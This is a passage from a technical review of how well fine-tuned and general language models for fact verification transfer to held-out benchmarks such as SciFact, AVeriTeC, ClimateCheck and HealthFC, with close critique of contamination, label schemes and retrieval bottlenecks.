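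GPT-4o, with no fine-tuning, beat both trained models on all three left-out datasets. It scored 74% on FEVER, 75% on SciFact and 74% on HoVer, while the trained models scored between 63% and 70%. GPT-4o had an advantage on HoVer because the researchers had used it to pick test claims with clearer verdicts. They also kept only the HoVer claims that need two pieces of evidence.

### DecomposeRL: an uncertain left-out set

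Roy Dipta and colleagues started with 155,506 claims from 14 datasets and kept 5,464. They removed near-duplicates, claims that were too easy, and claims whose labels looked wrong based on MiniCheck-7B's confidence in the official verdict. Their model writes questions about the claim, answers them from the document and then answers "supported" or "refuted". The reward depends on both the verdict and the questions. For example, the reward for a question is higher if dropping its answer would change a correct verdict to a wrong one.

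The nine familiar test sets include FEVER, PubHealth and FoolMeTwice. The two left-out ones are LLM-AggreFact and CoverBench, a benchmark of complex claims with long evidence. The results on these two are quite different:

| Model | CoverBench | LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted for a verdict only | 52.5 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted to reason step by step | 59.7 | 77.2 |
| The same model after training | 62.5 | 77.0 |
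| MiniCheck-7B | 54.6 | 80.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to ask itself questions | 68.6 | 78.9 |

Training adds nothing on LLM-AggreFact and about three points on CoverBench, compared with giving the untrained model a step-by-step prompt. Compared with giving it a prompt that asks only for a verdict, training adds an average of six points on left-out datasets, more than twice the gain on datasets used in training. How much transfer appears therefore depends heavily on how well the researchers prompted the untrained model.

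It is also unclear whether LLM-AggreFact was left out. An appendix states that neither benchmark contributed to training, but the paper's table of training sources lists LLM-AggreFact with 30,420 claims at the start and 1,069 in the final set, more than any other source. The claims may come from the validation part of the benchmark, since the test part has only 29,320. If the table is right, CoverBench is the only left-out dataset in the study.

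Removing any one of the five rewards for good questions that the researchers tested lowered the average on familiar datasets by at most 0.7 points, but lowered the average on left-out datasets by 1.7 to 4.8 points. Without the reward for necessary questions, the left-out average was 65.0, below the 68.5 of the untrained model reasoning step by step. Training that looks harmless on familiar data can thus make a model worse on other data, although an average of two datasets is weak evidence.

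A version trained with only 10% of the labels scored 69.7 on the left-out datasets, compared with 69.8 for the version trained with all of them. However, the researchers needed more than 10% of the labels overall, because they had already used the labels of the whole pool to choose and balance the training claims.

### How unfamiliar are the left-out datasets?

Researchers disagree about which datasets count as familiar to a model. He and colleagues trained on FEVEROUS and EX-FEVER and treated FEVER as left out. Roy Dipta and colleagues had the same two datasets in their training pool, but not FEVER, and counted FEVER as familiar because it shares a source with them. FEVER, HoVer, FEVEROUS and EX-FEVER all use Wikipedia as evidence, so a model trained on one and tested on another is given new claims but much the same kind of text.

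Zheng and Lee's left-out datasets also closely resemble datasets in their training pool. VitaminC uses Wikipedia, like FEVEROUS and HoVer, and SciFact uses research abstracts, like HealthVer. LLM-AggreFact, whose claims are written by models, is the least similar, and its gain was among the smallest. This fits the idea that much of the gain comes from overlap in the kind of text or the labelling rules, though LLM-AggreFact also has less room for improvement because it lacks the NEI verdict.

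Dropping the NEI label or merging it with another label also makes transfer look easier, because a checker with only two verdicts, such as DecomposeRL's, does not have to apply another dataset's criteria for NEI.

All these benchmarks also provide cleaner evidence than a fact-checker would find. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) points out that FEVER, SciFact and AVeriTeC all assume clean, complete evidence and don't test models on degraded evidence.

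### Benchmarks in the pretraining text

A dataset left out of fine-tuning may still have been in the model's pretraining data. FEVER, SciFact and VitaminC were all public years before the 2024 models in these studies. A model pretrained on the test claims and their labels could score well without checking anything.

Roy Dipta and colleagues removed any training claim that closely resembled a test claim, using both word overlap and similarity of meaning. This protects against overlap between the test claims and the fine-tuning pool, but not against any test claims that appeared in Qwen2.5's pretraining text. None of the three studies measured overlap with pretraining text.

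The share of a benchmark that appears in pretraining text can vary widely. *WinoWhat* (2025), a paper about tests of common-sense reasoning, cites a finding that one large text collection contained 58.2% of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of pronoun puzzles. Another collection, The Pile, contained around 30%. Only 1.1% of the validation examples in WinoGrande, a later test of the same kind whose creators had kept the test labels private, appeared online. These figures don't measure the overlap for FEVER or SciFact, but they show that most of a public benchmark can appear in pretraining text.

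Searching for exact copies of test items may fail to detect leaked ones. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites an experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model reached GPT-4's level by overfitting to leaked benchmarks. Paraphrased or translated test items got past the standard filters.

The claim-only test by Usmanova and colleagues comes closest to measuring memorisation in fact verification. Llama 3.1 70B beat random guessing on AVeriTeC without seeing any evidence, but the test can't distinguish memorised verdicts from ordinary knowledge of the news.

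### Tests of newer models

Most of the general models in these comparisons date from 2024. Apart from Kumar's GPT-5 results on SciFact and HealthVer, *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (Vinod and Erk, 2026) reports one of the few scores for a newer model. The test used the supported and refuted claims in Climate-FEVER, with each claim's five evidence sentences joined into one document. GPT-5 Mini scored 67.9 in balanced accuracy, compared with 69.7 for OpenAI's older reasoning model o1 and 69.1 for MiniCheck-7B.

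These are low scores for a two-verdict task. Pan and colleagues' FEVER-trained RoBERTa-large had a macro-F1 of 74.7 on nearly the same claims, although the measure and perhaps the selection of claims differ. GPT-5 Mini correctly labeled only 54% of the supported claims, and its balanced accuracy implies that it correctly labeled about 82% of the refuted ones. It probably applied a stricter standard than the annotators, who accepted some loose matches as support. A more capable model won't necessarily agree more often with labels like these.

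Newer models have also been tested on LLM-AggreFact. *GauntletScore* describes a 2026 experiment by Do Rosario and Atef on 495 of its claims, in which a frontier model and a cheaper model built for such decisions were statistically tied in accuracy but made different mistakes. With so few claims, the experiment could have missed a real difference of a few points. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ran ten closed models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on AggreFact, the source of two of LLM-AggreFact's datasets. The study examines the confidence that models report in their judgments and doesn't test whether fine-tuning on one dataset helps on another.

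## Complete fact-checking systems compared across datasets

In most of the experiments so far, researchers gave the model its evidence. A complete system has to search for evidence itself, and a bad search can lead to a wrong verdict even if the model judges evidence well.

DeHaven and Scott (2023), in *BEVERS*, moved a system built for FEVER to SciFact. They retrained its models but kept its steps almost unchanged: find documents by matching words, pick sentences, and give a verdict. On verdicts alone, the system reached an F1 of 73.2, the best result on SciFact at the time. When it also had to pick the right evidence sentences, it scored 58.1, nine points behind the leader. DeHaven and Scott attribute this to their search, which often misses abstracts that use different words from the claim.

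### Two systems from the AVeriTeC competition

The most detailed comparison of complete systems, by Usmanova and colleagues, includes two entries from a 2025 competition on checking real claims against web pages. The competition's rules, described in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025), limited teams to openly available models running on a single graphics card for an average of at most one minute per claim. A correct verdict earned points only if the system had also found adequate evidence.

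*AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025) describes the winning system, AIC CTU. It cuts web pages into pieces of up to 2,048 characters, finds the 40 closest in meaning to the claim, and keeps ten that differ from one another. Qwen3, a language model with 14 billion parameters, then reads these with their surrounding text, writes questions and answers about the claim, and gives a verdict.

SANCTUARY (Dharamvaram and Hakak, 2025) came third. A small language model first predicts the verdict and writes hypothetical questions and passages about the claim. The system then searches for real text that resembles them, and a larger model, Phi-4, judges the results.

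Both teams prompted general language models to give the verdicts and did not fine-tune them. AIC CTU's prompt includes examples from AVeriTeC's training set, and Dharamvaram and Hakak chose some of their settings on its development set. AVeriTeC is therefore the systems' home dataset, and other datasets test transfer. (Usmanova and colleagues write that both systems were developed for encyclopedic claims like FEVER's, which doesn't match the teams' own descriptions.)

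The competition made the search easier than it would be in practice. The organisers supplied about 1,019 web addresses per claim, of which 593 had usable text. They included the pages the annotators had used and found the others with search queries based partly on the annotators' questions and answers.

Even so, the winner scored only 33.2%, SANCTUARY 25.3% and the organisers' baseline 20.2%. SANCTUARY had scored 37.6% on the development claims, which date from 2020; the test claims date from 2024. Its lower test score may partly reflect newer events missing from the language models' pretraining data, although the two scores come from different computing set-ups.

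### Four datasets, four rankings

Usmanova and colleagues ran both systems on AVeriTeC, SciFact, ClimateCheck and Climate-FEVER. They also tested Llama 3.1 with and without search results, and trained simpler models on each dataset, including Longformer, an encoder for long texts. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

| System | Trained on the tested dataset | Uses evidence | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | Climate-FEVER |
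|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | no | no | 23.3 | 33.2 | 32.8 | 21.8 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | yes | no | 37.1 | 39.6 | 59.5 | 36.8 |
| Longformer | yes | no | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | no | 43.4 | 39.3 | 44.8 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with search | no | yes | 43.2 | 44.9 | 32.0 | 34.7 |
| SANCTUARY | no | yes | 48.2 | 70.0 | 31.45 | 38.9 |
| AIC CTU | no | yes | 37.1 | 48.2 | 28.7 | 33.6 |

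SANCTUARY has the highest score on three of the datasets. It leads by 22 points on SciFact, but its two-point lead over logistic regression on Climate-FEVER is too small to be meaningful with about 154 test claims. On ClimateCheck it scores 31.45, slightly below random guessing.

Some of these differences arise because AVeriTeC and Climate-FEVER have a fourth verdict, for conflicting evidence, which is rare. On AVeriTeC, SANCTUARY's F1 is 73 for supported claims and 83 for refuted ones, but only 19 for NEI and 18 for conflicting evidence. Its average F1 over supported and refuted claims alone is higher on AVeriTeC (78) than on SciFact (71).

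The published AVeriTeC accuracies are consistent with a test on 500 claims, the size of the dataset's development set. In that set 61% of claims are refuted, so if the systems were tested on it, always answering "refuted" would score 61%. SANCTUARY's 70.9% would be about ten points better than that, while AIC CTU (60.6%) and Longformer (57.5%) would be no better.

The ranking of the two competition systems also depends on the measure. SANCTUARY beats AIC CTU on macro-F1 on all four datasets, although AIC CTU finished ahead in the competition. When Usmanova and colleagues also scored the evidence, AIC CTU led on AVeriTeC by 53.6 to 22.0, and SANCTUARY led on the other three. For this they used an older version of the competition's measure, which compares evidence mainly by its wording. The organisers replaced that version for 2025 because it agreed poorly with human judgments. In the competition,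 AIC CTU scored 41 on the old measure, below the baseline's 50, but won on the new one.

### Training on ClimateCheck against transferring to it

On ClimateCheck, logistic regression and Longformer beat SANCTUARY by 28 and 29 points. Usmanova and colleagues trained both on ClimateCheck's training claims, while the language models and the competition systems had been given none of them, so part of the lead comes from the usual advantage of in-domain training over transfer. The two trained models also received only the claims as input, and on ClimateCheck a claim's wording reveals a lot about its label.

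A fairer test would train one of the language models on ClimateCheck with evidence, or train the simple classifiers on a different dataset and test them on ClimateCheck. Usmanova and colleagues did neither, so their comparison can't show whether simple classifiers transfer better than large systems. On SciFact, where the label is much harder to guess from the claim alone, the same two simple classifiers trail SANCTUARY by 26 points or more.

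The size of the gap on ClimateCheck is also uncertain because the published tables are inconsistent. SANCTUARY's F1 scores for the three verdicts average 51.0, but its published average is 31.45. For Llama 70B with search, the scores average 49.9, but the published average is 32.0. If the scores per verdict are correct, SANCTUARY is the best of the systems not trained on ClimateCheck and trails Longformer by about ten points.

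SANCTUARY's competition-style score on ClimateCheck is 46.0, while its accuracy is 37.0. The competition-style score counts only correct verdicts with adequate evidence, so it can't be higher than accuracy on the same claims. This is further evidence that the evaluations used different claims.

### How much of the failure comes from the search

Usmanova and colleagues tried to separate retrieval errors from verdict errors. They ran the same Llama models with no evidence and with retrieved evidence, and also replaced the retrieved evidence with gold evidence. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

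| Model and change | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | Climate-FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, from no evidence to retrieved | +21.6 | +0.3 | −24.4 | +3.9 |
| Llama 70B, from no evidence to retrieved | +6.8 | +0.3 | −19.4 | +20.1 |
| Llama 8B, from retrieved to gold | +16 | +19 | +14 | +20 |
| Llama 70B, from retrieved to gold | +14 | +18 | +15 | +22 |

They conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. The SciFact results support this most clearly, since retrieved evidence added almost nothing and gold evidence added 18 or 19 points. The 20-point gain for Llama 70B on Climate-FEVER is a weaker measure of search quality, because without evidence the model had labeled over 85% of the claims as refuted.

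Finding relevant abstracts is hardest on ClimateCheck, which has 394,269 abstracts to search, compared with 5,183 in SciFact. AIC CTU's first five results included 73% of the relevant abstracts on SciFact and 10% on ClimateCheck. SANCTUARY's included 12% on ClimateCheck.

ClimateCheck's claims also share fewer words with their evidence. The overlap, measured as the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both, averages 0.047 on ClimateCheck and between 0.087 and 0.122 on the other datasets. For one post that reads roughly "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast", the search returned an unrelated abstract about sea-surface temperature.

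A search method that does better on one dataset may do worse on another. In its first five results on SciFact, plain word matching found 22% of the relevant abstracts, far fewer than AIC CTU, but on AVeriTeC it found more of the evidence (12.6%) than either competition system (7.7% and 7.5%). The comparison also depends on the number of results. With 20 results on SciFact, word matching found 81% of the relevant abstracts and AIC CTU found 75%.

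However, poor retrieval can't fully explain the ClimateCheck results. Adding the gains from gold evidence to the accuracies with retrieved evidence gives about 42% for Llama 8B and 50% for Llama 70B, still below the 52.6% and 53.9% they scored with no evidence.

Accuracy may have dropped with retrieved evidence because the models can't match casual posts to scientific abstracts, even when they have the right abstract. Or the tests with and without evidence may have used different claims. The accuracies without evidence correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 605 claims, and those with evidence to whole numbers out of 142. Usmanova and colleagues describe the two settings as identical, but if the claims differed, the drops of 24.4 and 19.4 points don't measure how much retrieved evidence lowers accuracy.

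The gains from gold evidence on AVeriTeC probably also overstate what better search could achieve. The annotators wrote that evidence as questions and answers chosen to settle the claim, and they could draw on the original fact-checking article. Even a perfect search engine would return whole web pages, and the model would still have to extract the relevant parts.

Usmanova and colleagues repeated the test with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, on a small sample. These are the numbers of correct verdicts:

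| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.8 | AVeriTeC, of 63 claims | ClimateCheck, of 55 claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 38 |
| Retrieved by word matching | 24 | 33 |
| Retrieved, with a second search when unsure | 30 | 31 |
| Gold | 55 | 39 |

On AVeriTeC, poor evidence more than halved the number of correct verdicts. The model did nearly as well with no evidence as with gold evidence, probably because its training data covered many of the claims. On ClimateCheck, the differences are at most eight claims, so chance could explain much of the variation.

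Oddly, the weaker Llama 70B was right on 70.8% of AVeriTeC claims with retrieved evidence, while Claude Opus 4.8 was right on only 38.1% of its sample. This may be because Opus more often answered NEI when the passages didn't settle the claim. That is the correct response to poor evidence, but it counts as wrong because the official verdict depends on evidence the model never saw.

### Finding sentences in a document that is already there

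Finding evidence is much easier when the system already has the right document. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues gave their system the source document for each claim and had it pick the five most relevant sentences. Those five included at least one gold sentence for 94% of SciFact's development claims, compared with 93% for word matching alone.

The FEVER-trained encoder labeled 74.3% of the SciFact claims correctly, similar to the three language models, which scored between 70% and 78%. On CliniFact it labeled 27.0% correctly, while the language models scored between 79% and 84%. All of the benchmark's NEI claims come from CliniFact, and all of its refuted claims come from SciFact. The encoder's decision rule almost never produced NEI, so it would have failed on the NEI claims in any field, and its low CliniFact score does not clearly show a failure to transfer to clinical research.

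Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues also tried accepting "supported" or "refuted" only when the encoder and a language model agreed, and answering NEI otherwise. With Qwen3 8B, the best of the language models, this corrected 11 wrong verdicts but made 133 correct ones wrong. When the two models agreed, their verdict was correct 91% of the time. They agreed on only 31% of the claims, though, so a fact-checker who relied on agreement would still have to check most claims by hand.

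Finding evidence becomes difficult again in larger collections. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) reports that complete systems reach an F1 of 0.7 to 0.8 on COVID-Fact and benchmarks like SciFact, but only 0.08 on MedExpert, which consists of long answers to medical questions. It identifies retrieval as the limit on performance when the search covers millions of passages. MedExpert differs from SciFact in ways other than search size, so the whole gap can't be attributed to retrieval.

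### Training a model to search the web

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenFC*, trained Qwen3-8B to choose its own searches instead of following a fixed procedure. The model can query a search engine or open a page, up to 30 times per claim, and decides when to stop and give a verdict. The researchers removed pages published after the claim and blocked fact-checking websites so that the model couldn't copy a published verdict.

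The researchers trained Qwen3-8B in two stages. First, a larger research model worked through claims while GPT-5.1 reviewed its proposed steps and corrected the bad ones. Qwen3-8B was trained to imitate the 4,361 attempts that reached the right verdict and passed the researchers' other checks. They then used reinforcement learning on 7,483 claims, each of which the model had got wrong at least once in three tries. A correct verdict earned most of the reward, with a small bonus for avoiding unnecessary searches.

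The training claims came from AVeriTeC, SciFact and QuanTemp++ (claims about numbers and dates). The training data excluded ClaimPlus (160 recent claims on many subjects), Climate-FEVER and HealthFC (750 health claims with verdicts from medical experts). The table gives accuracy.

| Dataset | Used in training | Qwen3-8B with search, before training | OpenFC | GPT-5.4 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
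| AVeriTeC | yes | 57.8 | 75.4 | 77.0 |
| SciFact, without NEI | yes | 68.6 | 89.9 | 79.3 |
| QuanTemp++ | yes | 49.9 | 86.9 | 65.2 |
| ClaimPlus | no | 55.0 | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Climate-FEVER | no | 42.3 | 47.2 | 45.6 |
| HealthFC | no | 30.0 | 57.3 | 55.9 |

Wang and colleagues report that OpenFC averages 70.4% across six datasets, the highest of any system they tested. The three datasets used in its training raise that average. OpenFC averages 84.1% on those three, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.4 with search. On the other three, the two systems score about the same, at 56.7% and 56.1%.

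Training raised accuracy by an average of 25 points on the datasets it included and 14 points on the held-out ones, so a little over half of the gain transferred. That share is within the range for language models that are given their evidence.

On two of the left-out datasets, the final accuracy is also close to that of always giving the same answer, which would get 56.4% on HealthFC (NEI) and 42.7% on Climate-FEVER ("supported"). This comparison understates OpenFC's ability, because it correctly labels about 80% of the supported and refuted claims in HealthFC and about 75% of those in Climate-FEVER. However, it recognises only 40% of the NEI claims in HealthFC and 6% in Climate-FEVER.

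Climate-FEVER's labels are part of the problem. A claim can be labeled "not enough information" (NEI) because five Wikipedia sentences didn't settle it, even if another web page does. Wang and colleagues excluded SciFact's NEI claims for a similar reason but kept Climate-FEVER's, so a model can lose points for correctly settling a claim with evidence from the web.

Searching the web lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on both datasets, from 61.5% to 55.9% on HealthFC and from 48.6% to 45.6% on Climate-FEVER. On HealthFC, the share of "not enough information" (NEI) claims it recognised correctly fell from 60% to 46%. A web search about a health claim usually finds pages that support or refute it, whereas HealthFC's experts based their verdicts on clinical trials and systematic reviews.

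On ClaimPlus, searching raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 51.3% to 66.9%. But the researchers banned fact-checking websites only for systems that used their tools, and GPT-5.4 used its own search tool. ClaimPlus comes from published fact-checks, so GPT-5.4 may have found some of the verdicts online. If so, OpenFC's near-tie with GPT-5.4 on this dataset is more impressive than it looks.

The training method also affected transfer. With ordinary reinforcement learning, accuracy rose by 5 to 12 points on the three training datasets but fell from 62.5% to 52.5% on ClaimPlus. Giving more weight to rare verdicts and rewarding efficient searching raised ClaimPlus accuracy to 65.6%. These results come from single runs on 160 claims, but DecomposeRL showed a similar pattern.

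### The claims that fact-checkers receive

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, and similar organisations use detection tools to find checkable claims in news, politics and social media, and people then decide which ones to check (*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, 2026). *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, lists other tools used in newsrooms, including Full Fact's "robochecking", which compares claims with official statistics.

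Accuracy figures for such tools on incoming claims are hard to find, so the evidence on transfer is limited to benchmarks. Even a benchmark made from real fact-checks may differ from what a newsroom would feed into a tool, because fact-checkers choose claims that seem worth checking and don't publish the result of every investigation. In the 2025 AVeriTeC test set, 72% of the claims are refuted and only 4% are NEI. Unselected claims would probably include far more true ones, and more that nobody can settle, so a tendency to answer "refuted" that helps on AVeriTeC would produce false alarms.

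Akhtar and colleagues note that fact-checkers often have tight budgets and that cost is a major factor in which tools they choose. This is partly why the competition limited teams to one graphics card. Ullrich and Drchal write that their winning system should assist an informed user and not replace a human fact-checker.
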